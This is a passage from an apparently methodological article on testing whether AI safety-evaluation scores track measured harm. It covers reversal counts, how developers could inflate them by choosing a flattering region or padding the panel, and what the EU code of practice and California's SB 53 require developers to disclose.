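| Simulation, changes of at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 12 |
| Challenging Prompts, changes of at least 1.5-fold | 7 of 13 | 2 |

The 27 cases are still not independent, since they cover the same nine categories three times. Directional accuracy also counts a wrong prediction about a trivial change the same as one about a fivefold increase, so an evaluator should report the sizes of the errors with it.

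These measures require harm data from at least two releases. A developer with harm data for only one model can still compare forecasts with actual rates but can't test predictions of change. If the proxy is a score rather than a rate, a correlation may be the only option.

### Is the count too pessimistic?

Two hypothetical categories could reverse the nine-category correlation, but developers could reasonably object that nobody will ever find two that damaging. The panel expansions by Wang and colleagues showed that this objection is right when the count is used as a forecast.

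The decision rule uses the count differently, to test whether readers can trust the correlation's sign without seeing the omitted results. Assuming the worst case is appropriate here because only the evaluator has seen those results.

An evaluator who thinks the worst-case count gives the wrong impression can also report a count based on less extreme results. In the nine-category panel, violence lowers Pearson's correlation more than any other category. Reversing the correlation would take 11 added copies of violence, compared with two added results at the worst corners. Readers can see from both counts that the sign could change easily in principle, but probably not through more results like the ones in the panel.

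### Choosing a flattering region

An evaluator who wants a high count can choose a small admissible region. For the 60 category–deployment pairs, the count depends heavily on how far from the average the added results may be:

| Distance on both axes, in standard deviations | Approximate error when the forecast is too high | Reversal count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15-fold | 55 |
| 1.5 | 70-fold | 25 |
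| 2 | 300-fold | 14 |
| 3 | 7,000-fold | 7 |

(The errors assume that all 60 pairs are about as spread out as GPT-5.4's. When the forecast is too low, the errors at each distance are about twice as large.)

Publishing the whole table leaves little room to select a flattering result. Yang and Chen do something similar for hidden variants by giving a curve instead of a single number. In one of their illustrations, a lead survives up to 17 hidden variants if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56. Readers who doubt that assumption can use the curve to find the number of variants for a lower correlation.

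If there is room for only one region, its limits should come from something the evaluator doesn't control, such as the range of possible scores or the range in an earlier study. It also helps to state the region as a size of error, because few readers can judge whether 2 standard deviations is plausible, but many will have a view on whether a forecast could be wrong by a factor of 300. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21.

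### Padding the panel

A developer could also raise the reversal count by adding results that follow the trend. Suppose someone adds six genuine earlier results to GPT-5.4's nine: the three for harassment, all high on both axes, and the three for extremism, all low on both. Pearson's correlation rises from 0.40 to 0.58, and the reversal count, with the same admissible region as before, rises from two to five.

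Counting linked results as one exposes the padding. The padded panel still contains only nine categories, and adding two new categories, each with results for all four releases, would still reverse the correlation. A rule fixed in advance for which results to include would prevent the padding, because no sensible rule would admit the earlier results for harassment and extremism but exclude those for sexual content and violence.

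Padding is harder to detect when the added results are not linked. A developer could include several models with their safety training removed, each of which would increase the numerator and therefore the count. If the purpose is to compare well-guarded models, the developer should report the correlation and the count for those models alone.

Padding a panel with results near its middle barely raises the number of additions needed to reverse Pearson's correlation, because those results add almost nothing to the numerator. It can still raise the count for a rank correlation, since a larger panel in the same order takes more additions to reverse. Readers therefore have reason to suspect padding if the rank counts are high, the Pearson count is low and many of the results lie close together.

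### What disclosure rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online in a copy from the Future of Life Institute, includes rules on evaluating the most advanced models. Before releasing a model, a developer following the code must generally give the EU's AI Office a report containing "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

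This comes fairly close to requiring a list of omitted results, because an unfavourable result can be as relevant as a favourable one. But the developer decides which results are relevant, and the reporting provisions don't require it to list the runs it left out. The public may see much less than the AI Office does, because developers publish only a summary with high-level descriptions of the results, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

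The code also requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning they are calibrated well enough to serve "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A developer may show this by documenting how varied the test environment is and how it differs from real use. The code's definition and its appendix on evaluations do not require a reversal count or any comparison between test scores and measured harm. But if later evidence seriously undermines an evaluation's external validity, the developer may have to update its report. A correlation that changed sign after release could arguably count as such evidence.

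Outside auditors may get more information under the code than the public does. Developers must give independent evaluators adequate information, including past evaluation results where appropriate, and an auditor could use this requirement to ask for the omitted results. The code also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025), requires less detail. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

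SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that published a reassuring correlation while holding results that reversed it might break this rule, but only if the correlation concerned a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. SB 53 doesn't require developers to list omitted runs or to check proxy scores against measured harm.

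Most of the nine Challenging Prompts categories would probably fall outside both sets of rules. The EU code lists four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must consider other risks too, but harassment might never qualify as systemic. A developer that discloses omitted results for ordinary harms like harassment is probably doing so voluntarily.
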